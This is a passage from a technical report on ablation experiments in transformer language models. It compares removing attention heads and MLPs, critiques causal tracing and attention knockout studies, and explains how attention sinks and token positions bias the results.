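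An easy programming mistake is to try to remove one head by zeroing 64 of the numbers that the attention module returns, such as numbers 193 to 256 for the fourth head. This deletes what all 12 heads write to those 64 dimensions of the residual stream and leaves the fourth head's writes to the other 704 dimensions in place.

Huang found this mistake in an existing program and compared it with the correct method on GPT-2 Small. Each prompt listed four random words and then repeated the first three, and the model had to supply the fourth. For each of the 144 heads, Huang measured how much each method lowered the log-probability of the correct word. The two methods' scores had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads shared no heads. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative with six layers, the correlation was 0.001. A program with this mistake runs normally and produces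 a plausible ranking, so Huang's code first tests that the ablation changes only the chosen head's 64 numbers.

Switching off a whole module is simpler, because the researcher can zero its output. For an attention module, this also removes the bias $b_O$, which would remain if the researcher zeroed all 12 heads before the multiplication by $W_O$. Likewise, zeroing an MLP's output removes its final bias, while zeroing its 3,072 neurons leaves that bias in the residual stream. Mean ablation gives the same result either way, because the average output already includes the bias.

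### Heads that matter for a copying task

Huang used half of the prompts to pick the five heads with the largest effects and the other half to measure those heads' effects. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 nats on average, compared with 0.029 for randomly chosen heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers.

The five heads clearly matter for this task, but it is less clear that they matter for copying in particular. Removing them also lowered the log-probability of the right answer to simple sums. GPT-2 Small's accuracy on the sums was already 0%, so it could not fall further. The effect on copying was 0.139 nats larger than the effect on the sums, but about 8% of random sets of five heads showed at least as large a difference. When Huang repeated the experiment with 500 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats, and about 27%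 of random sets matched it.

Three of the five heads are in the first layer, one in the second and one in the last. In the standard account of this kind of copying, an early head records at each word which word came before it, and a head in a later layer uses that record to find the word to copy. A first-layer head could perform only the first step. It could also rank high because all later layers depend on its output. Huang removed heads only by setting their outputs to zero, which never occurred in training, and doesn't claim that these heads carry out the copying.

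### One head compared with an MLP

*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* gives KL divergences for all 60 heads in five layers of GPT-2 Small. The largest was 0.005 nats, for a head in layer 11 (the last, counting from zero). The effect of ablating that layer's MLP was about 24 times as large, or roughly 0.12 nats. But an MLP is also 24 times the size of a head:

| Part of one GPT-2 Small layer | Calculation | Weights, without biases |
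|---|---|---|
| One head | 4 × 768 × 64 | 0.197 million |
| Attention module | 12 heads | 2.36 million |
| MLP | 2 × 768 × 3,072 | 4.72 million |

Per weight, the strongest head had about as much effect as the MLP. But effects don't have to grow in proportion to the number of weights, so dividing by size doesn't make the comparison fair. Comparing whole attention and MLP modules is fairer because they differ in size by only a factor of two.

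Adding up the scores of single heads doesn't give the score of the whole module. Let $a_h$ be the change in the logits from removing head $h$. For small changes, KL divergence is about half the variance of the logit change, so removing all 12 heads gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_h a_h\Big) = \sum_h \tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(a_h) + \sum_{h<k} \mathrm{Cov}(a_h, a_k)$$

The first term on the right is the sum of the single-head scores. If each of the 12 heads in the last layer had the maximum score of 0.005 nats, the sum would be 0.06 nats. This equals the total only if the heads' effects on the logits are uncorrelated. If all the heads changed the logits in the same way, the total would be 144 times a single score, or 0.72 nats, although the approximation is rough for a change that large. If their effects cancelled, the total would be close to zero.

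The MLP's 0.12 nats falls inside this range, so the single-head results are compatible with the last attention module mattering either much less than the MLP or more. Removing the heads also changes the MLP's input, a change the formula leaves out.

### The last MLP in GPT-2 Small

*The Discrete Charm of the MLP* zeroes the MLP in the same layer and sorts tokens by the behaviour of seven of its neurons. These "consensus" neurons are active on most tokens for which a linear function could closely reproduce the MLP's output. They tend to fall silent where the MLP does something more complicated. The table shows five of the eight groups:

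| Consensus neurons active | Share of tokens | KL divergence (nats) | Rise in perplexity without the MLP | Probability of correct token, with MLP ÷ without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 7 | 2.3% | 0.414 | 43.3% | 1.15 |
| 2 of 7 | 3.8% | 0.315 | 31.6% | 1.05 |
| 4 of 7 | 10.6% | 0.238 | 19.1% | 0.97 |
| 6 of 7 | 29.2% | 0.206 | 14.7% | 0.90 |
| 7 of 7 | 25.9% | 0.212 | 10.1% | 0.85 |

The MLP changes the prediction most where none of the seven neurons is active, but there are few such tokens. The two groups with six or seven active neurons have much lower scores but account for about half of the total divergence, because they contain 55% of the tokens. The MLP therefore has a moderate effect almost everywhere.

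The average divergence, weighted by the number of tokens in each group, is 0.23 nats, about twice the value implied by *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* for the same MLP. That paper mostly uses prompts of 32 or 64 tokens, while *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* uses sequences of 1,024, and this difference in length may explain part of the gap. A ratio of MLP to attention scores is therefore hard to trust unless both scores come from the same text.

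The paper argues that the MLP adds only noise when all seven neurons are active, and that a faster model could skip it there. The last column seems to support this, since the correct token is less likely with the MLP than without it. However, perplexity on the same tokens is 10.1% higher without the MLP. Both results can be true if the last column compares average probabilities, which depend mostly on easy tokens. Suppose the MLP lowers the correct token's probability from 0.8 to 0.7 at one position and raises it from 0.01 to 0.02 at another. The average probability falls from 0.405 to 0.36, but the average loss also falls, by 0.28 nats, so skipping the MLP would make the model worse at predicting text.

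The last layer isn't typical of the network, since the full pattern of seven neurons appeared only there. The paper did not find the full pattern in GPT-2 Medium or Large.

Like a single attention head, a single MLP neuron can look unimportant when removed alone, even if the module it belongs to matters a great deal. One neuron in the last layer is active on 94.7% of the tokens for which all seven consensus neurons are inactive, yet zeroing it alone changed perplexity by less than 0.1% in every group.

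### Adding up single ablations

*On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* makes the clearest numerical claim that MLPs matter more than attention heads, though for a larger model, the 32-layer Llama 3 8B. The model had to transform sentences, for example by turning "She can swim" into "Can she swim?". The score for each head or MLP was the drop in the probability of the correct token when that component alone was set to zero. MLPs accounted for 65% of the total effect across all layers, and attention heads for 35%.

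These sums show each component's share of the total effect only if its effect is the same whether or not the others are present. This fails when two components can do the same job. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.80 and two heads both copy it from the prompt. Removing either head lowers the probability to 0.78, because the other still copies the token, but removing both lowers it to 0.10. Removing only the MLP lowers it to 0.60. The MLP's share of the summed drops is then 83% (0.20 of 0.24) if the heads are removed one at a time, but 22% (0.20 of 0.90) if they are removed together as one module.

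The assumption also fails when one component depends on another. If a head brings information about "France" to the last position and an MLP turns it into "Paris", removing either one stops the model from predicting "Paris". Adding the two effects then counts the same loss twice.

The result probably understates the importance of attention because heads can duplicate each other. Llama 3 8B has 1,024 heads but only 32 MLPs. If heads in the same layer do the same work, removing one leaves its duplicates in place, so the sum understates their combined effect. Removing an MLP removes all of its duplicate neurons together. The MLPs also contain about 81% of the weights in the model's modules, so their 65% share of the summed effect is smaller than their size would suggest. The result is therefore only weak evidence that MLP modules matter more than attention modules, even for this task.

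### The function of head L10H7

A head with a small average effect can still have a definite function. McDougall and colleagues studied GPT-2 Small's head 10.7, also written L10H7, on ordinary web text. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head lowers that word's probability, as in the "love and war" example. In a sample from the 5% of tokens where mean ablation of the head had the greatest effect, 80% fitted this description.

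They then looked for the mechanism in the weights that determine what the head outputs after attending to a token. For every token in the vocabulary, they calculated how attending to it would change the logits of all tokens. If the head suppresses copying, attending to "love" should lower the logit of "love" more than almost any other. For 84.7% of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell most.

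Another part of the head determines where it attends. To suppress a repetition, the head must attend to an earlier "love" when the model is about to predict "love". McDougall and colleagues gave the head the vector that represents predicting a token and measured how strongly it matched each token in the vocabulary. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the best match was the predicted token itself. This calculation used an idealized input, and they found that it didn't fully reproduce the head's behaviour on real text.

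GPT-2 uses the same vectors for embedding and unembedding, so the head might simply attend to tokens that resemble each other. To test this, McDougall and colleagues replaced the prediction vector with the vector that represents the token as an input. The head's preference for the same token became much weaker, so it appears to respond to what the model is about to predict.

Finally, McDougall and colleagues used ablation to test the explanation. At each position, they kept the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was most likely to predict next, and only the part that lowered those tokens' logits. They replaced everything else with averages. The stripped-down head accounted for 76.9% of the original head's direct effect, as measured by KL divergence. Restricting only what the head writes preserved 81.1%, and restricting only where it attends preserved 95.2%. In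 the 1% of tokens where the head mattered most, both restrictions together preserved 88.1%.

Earlier researchers had noticed L10H7 on narrow tasks, where it looked harmful because it lowered the probability of the correct answer. The correct answer in those prompts is a name that has already appeared, which is what the head suppresses. An ablation score from such a task would have misrepresented the head's role on general text. Heads like L10H7 also affect the results of ablating earlier copying heads, because they write less when those heads are missing.

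### Hybrid models with a partner for attention

In most small models, attention is the only component that moves information between positions. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* studies two models that also use another component to do this. Of the 24 layers in Qwen3.5-0.8B, 6 use ordinary attention and 18 use linear attention, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of comparing each position with all earlier ones. Each of the 36 layers in Falcon-H1-0.5B runs attention in parallel with a state-space component, which also keeps a running summary.

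The paper removes every component of one type and measures perplexity on Wikipedia text:

| Model | Removed | Perplexity (intact → ablated) | Ratio | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 18 linear-attention layers | 7.6 → 268,337 | 35,200 | 10.47 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 6 attention layers | 7.6 → 625 | 82 | 4.41 |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | 36 state-space components | 5.6 → 295 | 53 | 3.96 |
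| Falcon-H1-0.5B | 36 attention components | 5.6 → 17.7 | 3.2 | 1.15 |

The paper concludes that, in both models, the component paired with attention contributes more to next-token prediction than attention does. The Falcon result supports this well, because both ablations remove one component from every layer and leave the MLPs in place. The Qwen ablations skip whole layers, including their MLPs, and skip three times as many linear-attention layers as attention layers. Loss rises by an average of 0.58 nats per skipped linear-attention layer and 0.74 nats per skipped attention layer. These averages are crude because the effects of skipping individual layers aren't additive, but they show that the large ratio for Qwen could be due to the number of layers skipped.

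On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, Falcon scored 22.4% without its state-space components and 22.8% without attention. Both scores are near the 25% expected from random guessing, so MMLU can't show which removal did more harm. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, Falcon scored 26.5% without the state-space components and 36.9% without attention, so removing the state-space components did more harm.

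#### Random layers as a control

The study also removed random sets of layers from Qwen3.5-0.8B to test whether the type of layer matters or only the number. Removing six random layers gave an average perplexity of 41,154 over five trials, about 66 times the 625 from removing the six attention layers. The paper suggests that the attention layers may be more redundant than arbitrary ones, but cautions that the results varied widely between trials.

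That interpretation depends on one of the five trials, in which the random set included the first layer and perplexity reached 204,370. The other four trials averaged 350, compared with 625 after removing the six attention layers. Those four are the fairer control because the attention layers all come after the first layer. On that comparison, removing the attention layers did more damage than removing six random layers.

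The paper also compares the hybrid with Qwen2.5-0.5B, an ordinary Transformer with 24 layers. Removing six random layers multiplied average perplexity by about 641,000 in the Transformer and about 5,400 in the hybrid, a 119-fold difference. With 18 layers removed, the difference was about 20-fold. The paper suggests that the hybrid tolerates damage better because neighbouring layers of the other type can compensate. But a random set of six layers has a 25% chance of including the first layer, and one such trial can determine the average. A convincing comparison would remove the same layer positions from both models and average the losses instead of the perplexities.

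#### Early, middle and late thirds

The study also removed one type of component from Falcon, 12 layers at a time. The table gives the accuracy that remained on MMLU, where the intact model scored 56.8%, and on the GSM8K math problems, where it scored 40%.

| Removed component and test | Early third | Middle third | Late third |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-space, MMLU | 25.5% | 45.4% | 53.8% |
| Attention, MMLU | 27.8% | 44.1% | 55.3% |
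| State-space, GSM8K | 2% | 28% | 16% |
| Attention, GSM8K | 4% | 0% | 26% |

On MMLU, the depth of the removed components mattered far more than their type. On the math problems, type made a clear difference in the middle third, where the model solved none of 50 problems without attention and 14 without the state-space components. The difference in the late third, 13 against 8, could easily be chance. The study didn't measure perplexity for the separate thirds, so depth may affect the next-token distribution differently from task performance.

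### Lesions in models of about 1 billion parameters

Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, compared attention with MLPs in five models of about 1 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. They zeroed 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the weights in one matrix of one layer, then gave the damaged model 20 prompts. They used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check the 112,426 responses for 21 symptoms adapted from tests for aphasia, a loss of language ability after brain damage.

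At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of responses after MLP damage and 56.8% after attention damage. The average number of symptoms was 1.445 after MLP damage and 1.350 after attention damage. MLP damage was more likely to produce unclear meaning, stock phrases and drift away from the topic, while attention damage disproportionately affected fluency and word forms. Lesions in early layers caused more problems with grammar and meaning, and lesions in the later middle layers caused more problems with fluency and word forms.

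The overall gap of 2.6 percentage points is small, especially since the MLP lesions removed more. In Llama 3.2-1B, each of the three MLP matrices has about 16.8 million weights, compared with 1 to 4.2 million for each of the four attention matrices. Zeroing any one of the MLP matrices also switches off the entire MLP, because the model multiplies the outputs of the first two and passes the product through the third. In attention, the same is true only of the value and output matrices. Without the query or key matrix, each head still moves information but takes a plain average over all the positions it can attend to. With lesions of equal size, attention damage might have caused as many symptoms as MLP damage, or more.

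Checking for symptoms is also a coarse way to measure a lesion's effect. A lesion can change the next-token distribution considerably without producing a recognizable symptom. A small change early in a response can lead to a very different text, because the model continues from its own output. Roll and colleagues found no detectable symptoms after removing components from single layers of a 7-billion-parameter model, but its next-token probabilities may still have changed.

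### When MLPs matter more than attention

The claim is safest as a comparison of one MLP with one head. An MLP is far larger than a head, and in GPT-2 Small, removing the last MLP had a much greater effect than removing any of the heads tested. This helps a researcher choose which single component to remove with the least harm, but it is only weak evidence about whether the model relies more on attention or on MLPs.

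There is little evidence from small models on whether removing a whole attention module or a whole MLP has the larger effect. The lesion study found only a slight difference, and the hybrid study never removed MLPs by themselves. In GPT-2 Small, the studies of the last layer measured its MLP and each of its heads separately, but not its whole attention module. A researcher could settle the question for a given model by zeroing each attention module and each MLP in turn and comparing the KL divergences on the same text. In GPT-2, this would still attribute some of the MLP's effect to attention, because the MLP receives the heads' output as part of its input.

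The answer also depends on the task. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* asks Llama-3.1-8B to choose the correct definition of a medical term, and measures how well each component's direct contribution to the logits identifies the right option. Three of the four best components were heads and one was an MLP. Some heads would be expected near the top because the model has 32 heads for every MLP, but the result shows that a single head can do about as well as a much larger MLP when the prompt lists the answer among several options.

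The claim can't hold for every text when it is applied to the whole network. If a researcher removed all the attention modules from GPT-2 Small, the prediction after "The capital of France is" would depend only on the word "is" and its position, whatever the MLPs did. Falcon-H1-0.5B lost only 1.15 nats without any attention because its state-space components could still carry information forward. Only attention can do this in GPT-2, so any prediction that depends on an earlier word requires it.

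## Experiments that change a single token position

Removing a layer, head or MLP at every position shows whether a prediction depends on that component, but not at which positions. Researchers ablate single positions to find which tokens hold the information behind a prediction, and at what depth that information reaches the position where it is used. The results are easy to overinterpret because causal masking and the order of the modules determine part of them regardless of training.

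### What the architecture fixes in advance

Suppose a researcher runs GPT-2 Small on "The capital of France is". At one position and one depth, they overwrite the residual stream with the stream from "The capital of Italy is". The score is the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions after "is". Many of the possible scores are certain in advance:

| Where the swap happens | "The", "capital", "of" | "France" | "is" |
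|---|---|---|---|
| Before layer 1 | 0 | full | 0 |
| After any of layers 1 to 11 | 0 | to be measured | to be measured |
| After layer 12 | 0 | 0 | full |

"Full" means the divergence between the model's ordinary predictions for the two prompts. The first three positions score zero because both prompts begin with the same words, and masking prevents those positions from attending to the country, which comes later. Before layer 1, the prompts differ only in the embedding of the country, so swapping that embedding turns one prompt into the other. After layer 12, no attention module remains, so only the residual stream at "is" can affect the prediction.

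The map has 65 cells, for 13 depths and five positions, and the architecture fixes the values of 43 of them. Even in an untrained model, the effect would start at the country and end at the last word, as long as the model's predictions for the two prompts differed. Those start and end points are therefore not a discovery about how information travels. The experiment can show only the depth at which the effect moves from "France" to "is", and whether it moves suddenly or gradually.

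The same constraint affects layer rankings. If a researcher removes each layer's output at "France" only, layer 12 scores exactly zero because no attention module follows it to carry its output to "is". Layer 11 has one such module after it, and layer 1 has eleven. This constraint therefore causes part of any decline in scores towards the late layers. Such a decline doesn't contradict the increase in damage that Lad and colleagues found near the end of the network, because their experiment removed layers at all positions, including the last.

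### How averaging can reverse a ranking

In a text of $T$ tokens, a change at position $j$ can alter only the predictions from $j$ onwards. Let $D_{j,t}$ be the KL divergence at position $t$ after a change at position $j$. The average over the whole text is

$$\bar D_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=j}^{T} D_{j,t}$$

An early change can add to every term, whereas a change at the last position can add to only one. Take a text of 100 tokens. One ablation, at the last position, produces a divergence of 2.0 nats there. Another, at the first position, produces 0.05 nats at every position:

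| Changed position | KL at the last position | Average over all positions | Average over positions it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Last | 2.0 | 0.02 | 2.0 |

The change at the last position affects the final prediction 40 times as much as the change at the first. Averaged over the text, however, it has less than half the effect of the change at the first position. This ranking depends on the length of the text. The two averages are equal at 40 tokens, and the change at the last position has the larger average effect in shorter texts.

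Averaging only over the positions that a change can affect removes this bias but introduces another. A change often affects the prediction at its own position most, and if the change is early in the sequence, averaging over many distant predictions dilutes this effect. Plotting $D_{j,t}$ against the distance $t-j$ separates local from distant effects.

An average over token positions can hide a reversal in an effect as well as a change in its size. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* has an example, though it compares whole models instead of ablations. A 3-billion-parameter model built by duplicating layers during training predicted early tokens worse than an ordinary model of the same depth, matched it at around position 1,000, and predicted later tokens better. Its average loss was lower, so a reader who saw only the average might think it was better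 at every position. A test on texts of 500 tokens would have favoured the ordinary model.

### Causal tracing

The best-known position-level method works by restoring activations in a damaged run. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, applied it to GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers (numbered from 0). They used 1,000 factual prompts that the model completes correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it continues with "Seattle". Causal tracing has four steps:

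1. Run the model on the prompt and store every activation. The correct answer had an average probability of 27.0%.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject, here "The Space Needle". The noise had three times the standard deviation of normal embeddings. The probability fell to 8.47%, a loss that the paper gives as 18.6 percentage points.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one layer and one position put back the stored residual stream from the first run. All later computation proceeds normally.
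4. Record how far the probability of the correct answer rises, then move to the next layer or position.

Two places stood out. One was the last token of the subject, in the early and middle layers, and the other was the last token of the prompt, in the late layers. Restoring one module's output had almost no effect, so for attention and MLPs Meng and colleagues restored ten neighbouring layers together. The last column below divides each rise by the 18.6 points lost:

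| What they restored | Position | Rise in probability (points) | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, layer 15 | last subject token | 8.7 | 47% |
| MLP outputs, ten layers around 17 | last subject token | 6.6 | 35% |
| Attention outputs, ten layers | last subject token | 1.6 | 9% |
| Attention outputs, ten layers around 32 | last prompt token | 8.0 | 43% |

The first figure is uncertain because the main text gives a rise of 8.7 points, while the appendix gives a probability of 15.0% after restoring layer 15, which would be a rise of only 6.5 points. The appendix also reports 19.5% when the best layer is chosen separately for each prompt. Some of the difference between 15.0% and 19.5% comes from picking the maximum of noisy values, but it also suggests that the peak is not at layer 15 for every fact.

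Meng and colleagues found the late site unsurprising. The prediction is read from the last position, so restoring the final stream there recovers the whole loss by construction. Attention must also bring information about the subject to that position at some depth. The measurement shows that this happens around layer 32 in GPT-2 XL.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" describes the site at the last subject token as a new discovery. Because of causal masking, this is the first position whose residual stream can contain the whole name, which makes it a natural place for such a site. But the model does not have to assemble the name there. Attention heads at the end of the prompt could collect the separate words directly, or one word could be enough. In the trace for "Windows Media Player" the decisive token was "Windows", and for "Mitsubishi Electric" it was "Mitsubishi".

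Meng and colleagues restored the residual stream at the last subject token while holding the MLP outputs there at their values from the noisy run. Restoring the lowest layers then had little effect, while restoring higher layers worked about as well as before. Restoring a low layer therefore seems to work by giving the middle MLPs a proper input. At higher layers, the stream already contains those MLPs' outputs. Holding the attention outputs fixed instead produced no similar difference between low and high layers.

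GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large, which are closer in size to the small models in this report, also showed strong MLP effects at the last subject token, though at different layers. The method needs strong noise, because noise with the same standard deviation as normal embeddings lowered the probability of the correct answer too little for a restoration to show much effect.

The division between MLPs and attention may not hold in all model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) blocked each module's output directly, arguing that Meng and colleagues' method of holding outputs fixed does not suppress attention enough. In Qwen-based models, early attention modules contributed more than the MLPs at the last subject token.

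A high recovery score also does not imply a high ablation score. Recovery shows that restoring an activation is enough to bring back part of the answer when the rest of the subject is damaged. If two positions both carried the fact, restoring either one could bring the answer back, but ablating only one in an intact run might change nothing.

### A sharper trace with a fitted constant

Adding noise to a subject's embeddings is a poor way to remove the subject, because it leaves traces of the original name and can push the model towards another name. Li and Janson therefore repeated the trace on GPT-2 XL with optimal ablation, which replaces the subject's embeddings with a constant fitted to damage the model's predictions as little as possible. They fitted the constant on 60% of the prompts and tested it on the rest.

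On the test prompts, the correct answer had a probability of 30.6% in the intact model, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant. Even the least damaging constant did more damage than noise because it contains no information about the particular subject, while noisy embeddings still contain some.

The two methods gave quite different pictures of attention at the last token:

| Restored attention outputs | Recovery after noise | Recovery after the constant |
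|---|---|---|
| Best window of five layers | 20.2% | 42.6% (layers 30 to 34) |
| Windows centred on layers 15 to 23, on average | 7.0% | 1.7% |

With the constant instead of noise, layers 30, 32 and 34 each recovered more than 8% on their own, so researchers could study single layers instead of assuming that neighbouring layers act jointly. The modest scores in the middle layers almost disappeared. Restoring these layers may have helped under noise because it displaced misleading content that the noise had introduced, not because they normally carry the fact.

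With noise corruption, windows of nine attention layers at the subject's positions had slightly positive scores from layer 0 to layer 30. With the constant, the high scores were at layers 0 to 5 and 25 to 30. A broad plateau in a causal trace may therefore come from the corruption method, and a ranking of the layers within it means little.

The percentages from the two studies are not directly comparable because Li and Janson used narrower windows and, when a restored run gave the correct answer a higher probability than the intact model did, did not count the excess.

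### Attention knockout

Causal tracing shows where useful information is, while attention knockout tests whether the prediction depends on one position attending to another at a given depth. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) set the attention score from position $r$ to position $c$ to minus infinity in every head of a layer. Softmax turns this score into a weight of zero and rescales the other weights so that they still sum to one.

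The rescaling has consequences. Let $\alpha$ be the head's normal weight on position $c$, $v_c$ the value vector there, and $u$ the weighted average of the value vectors at all other positions. The head's combined value vector before and after the knockout is

$$o = \alpha v_c + (1-\alpha)\,u, \qquad o' = u$$

The knockout removes the head's input from $c$ and multiplies its input from every other position by $1/(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the original attention weight on $c$. This factor is about 1.11 when $\alpha$ is 0.1 and 10 when $\alpha$ is 0.9.

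Geva and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 XL and to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, using about 1,200 factual prompts for each model. In GPT-2 XL, they blocked attention from the last position to a chosen group of positions over nine neighbouring layers at a time. They measured the relative change in the probability of the model's original answer.

Blocking the subject lowered that probability by up to 60%, with the largest drop in the middle and upper layers. Blocking the other words, which express the relation (such as "is owned by"), lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore seems to reach the last position before information about the subject.

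Another experiment let the last position read only one of the subject's tokens. The prediction usually stayed intact if that was the last subject token, but its probability typically fell by 50% to 100% if it was any other. This supports Meng and colleagues' finding with a method that adds no noise, and it shows that the final position reads from the last subject token.

Geva and colleagues acknowledge that knockout can't stop information that moved between the two positions in a layer before the block. Blocking several consecutive layers reduces this problem but shows less precisely where the transfer happens. Information can also reach the last position indirectly. In "Beats Music is owned by", that position could still get information about the subject from "is" or "owned" if it had already moved there. When only one layer was blocked at a time, blocking the relation words in GPT-2 XL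 caused no significant change, so their information probably moves over several layers.

Li and Janson also tested where this reading ends in GPT-2 XL by replacing the attention outputs at the last position with fitted constants in every layer after a chosen one. When the chosen layer was about 35 or later, the prediction loss was below 0.01. The last position had therefore received almost all the context needed for the prediction by that depth, with more than a quarter of the layers remaining.

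### Why the first token is a special case

Geva and colleagues found that blocking the first position usually lowered the probability substantially, whatever word was there. When they left the first position readable, blocking the subject lowered the probability by up to 40% instead of 60%. In GPT-J, blocking the relation words in layers 5 to 20 lowered it by about 20% when the first position was also blocked, and by less than 5% when it was not. The two peaks stayed in the same order, but a good part of their height came from blocking the first position.

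The cause is probably the attention sink, a tendency of many heads to place most of their weight on the first token. The value vector there is often close to zero, so when no other token is relevant to a head, it can attend to the first token and add very little to the stream. Blocking the first position forces that weight onto the other tokens. In the formula above, with $v_c = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.9$, the knockout raises the head's output from $0.1u$ to $u$. The head then adds ten times as much content from the other tokens, even though the knockout itself removes no content.

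Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, tested where the sink comes from in GPT-2 Small. They used 300 texts of 40 tokens each, covering ordinary language, mathematics and code. The score is the average attention that tokens in the second half of each text gave to the first position, in layers 4 to 11:

| Change to the model | Attention to the first position |
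|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| First token's embedding set to zero, position vector kept | 56.1% |
| First position given the second position's vector | 1.7% |
| Fixed bias removed from all queries | 25.1% |
| All MLPs skipped | 28.3% |

Nearly all the difference came from the first token's position vector, and almost none from the token's identity. Ran-Milo and colleagues trace the effect through three parts of the model. The first layer's MLP turns this position vector into a residual stream with very large values in a few dimensions. The weights that compute attention keys pick up those dimensions. Each head's query contains a fixed bias that matches the resulting key, so later tokens give the first position a high score whatever their content. Other model families lack one or another of these parts but still have attention sinks, so the explanation may not carry over to Pythia or SmolLM2.

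Researchers call these very large values massive activations. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, removed them by setting an MLP's output to zero at the first token only. In Llama 3 8B, doing this in the first layer was enough to keep the first token's stream no more than twice the size of the others, and no sinks formed. Before the ablation, 85% to 100% of heads gave the first token at least 30% of their attention on average.

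Pythia-410M builds up its massive activations in more than one stage. Ablating one stage only partly reduced the associated change in the residual stream, and ablating all of them eliminated it. A layer-by-layer sweep at the first token could therefore underestimate each layer's effect in Pythia-410M while giving one layer in Llama 3 8B a very large score.

A sink can also persist without massive activations. In GPT-2 models retrained to work without layer normalization, the first token's residual stream is no larger than those of other tokens, but most of the sink remains.

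These experiments measured attention and the geometry of the residual stream, but not how far the next-token distribution moved, so it remains unclear how much losing the attention sink changes a small model's predictions. Losing the sink could explain part of the catastrophic damage from removing the first layer, which Lad and colleagues attributed to the loss of an extended embedding. In GPT-2, removing that layer also deletes the MLP output on which the sink depends. Removing the first layer at every position except the first, and then at the first position alone, would separate the two effects.

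Sinks can also distort rankings of heads. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) ranked attention heads in Pythia by how much ablating each one changed the probability of the correct token. Many of the top heads attended mainly to the first token, especially early in training. Excluding heads whose highest weight was always on the first token missed some that were still becoming sinks. The paper instead compared training snapshots from before and after a capability appeared, and excluded any head whose attention to the first token had increased at every position.

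A simpler precaution is to leave the first position out of every ablation, as Li and Janson do with their padding token.

### Positions, words and what they carry

Replacing an activation with one from another prompt requires the two prompts to line up token by token. Prompts with "France" and "Italy" line up because each name is one token, but a two-token country name would move "is" from position 5 to position 6. A swap at position 5 would then replace the activation for "is" with the activation for the second token of the name.

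Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, ran into this limit with a 370-million-parameter Mamba model, which has 48 layers and no attention. For each layer and position, they swapped the layer's input at that position, using prompts that the model must complete with the correct one of three names. They could use only the three templates that place the names at the same positions. They also reported each way of changing the names separately, because each affects different positions and averaging them would make no sense. The largest shifts came from layers 0 and 39.

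Replacing an activation with zeros or an average requires no alignment between prompts. But an average taken at position 4 of ordinary text mixes names, verbs and punctuation, so using it removes different information from different sentences. Grouping positions by role, such as "last subject token", handles names of unequal length. It still averages cases like "Space Needle", where the model may need the whole name, with cases like "Mitsubishi Electric", where it doesn't.

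A token's role can also be confounded with its position. In Geva and colleagues' prompts, blocking the relation words did more damage, and across more layers, when the relation came before the subject. The relation words in those prompts include the first token, so the extra damage may come from blocking that token rather than from word order. Subject information reached the last position at the same layers in both orders.

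Ablating a position can also damage the prediction by removing information about a different word. In the Mamba model, layer 39 shifts each name one position forward before using it, so an ablation inside that layer at the comma after "Isaac" can remove "Isaac". A ranking of words by ablation score would attribute the name's effect to the comma.

Even when a swap changes the answer, what it transferred may not be obvious. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) asked the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the maximum of two numbers. When they copied activations from a prompt with 60 and 10 into one with 3 and 10, the model answered 3, not 60. The activations had carried the information that the first number was larger, and the model then took the first number from the second prompt. Checking only for the answer 60 would have made the swap look like a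 failure.

GPT-2 adds position vectors to the residual stream, so a vector copied from position 4 to position 6 still carries a signal for position 4. Models with rotary embeddings apply position inside the attention module instead, so a copied vector takes on the position where the researcher puts it.

One way to separate position from content is to put an unrelated sentence in front of the prompt and repeat the ablation. If the effect moves with "France", it depends on the word or its role, and if it stays at position 1, it depends on the position.

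## Experiments that remove or restore several components together

Single removals can mislead when components duplicate or depend on each other. Let $v(S)$ be the damage from removing a set of components $S$ together, and suppose that removing both A and B does damage $D$:

| How A and B are related | $v(A)$ | $v(B)$ | $v(A,B)$ | Interaction: $v(A,B)-v(A)-v(B)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | 0 | 0 | $D$ | $+D$ |
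| The model needs both | $D$ | $D$ | $D$ | $-D$ |
| Their effects add up | $D/2$ | $D/2$ | $D$ | 0 |

A ranking based on single removals puts components A and B at the bottom if they are interchangeable and at the top if the model needs both, although losing both harms the model equally in either case. A researcher has to remove A and B together to tell the two cases apart.

### A worked example with two tokens

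Redundancy can also come from self-repair, in which components change their output after an ablation. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, the correct one has a logit 3 higher, and one head directly contributes 2 of this difference.

| Case | Logit difference | Probability of correct token | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
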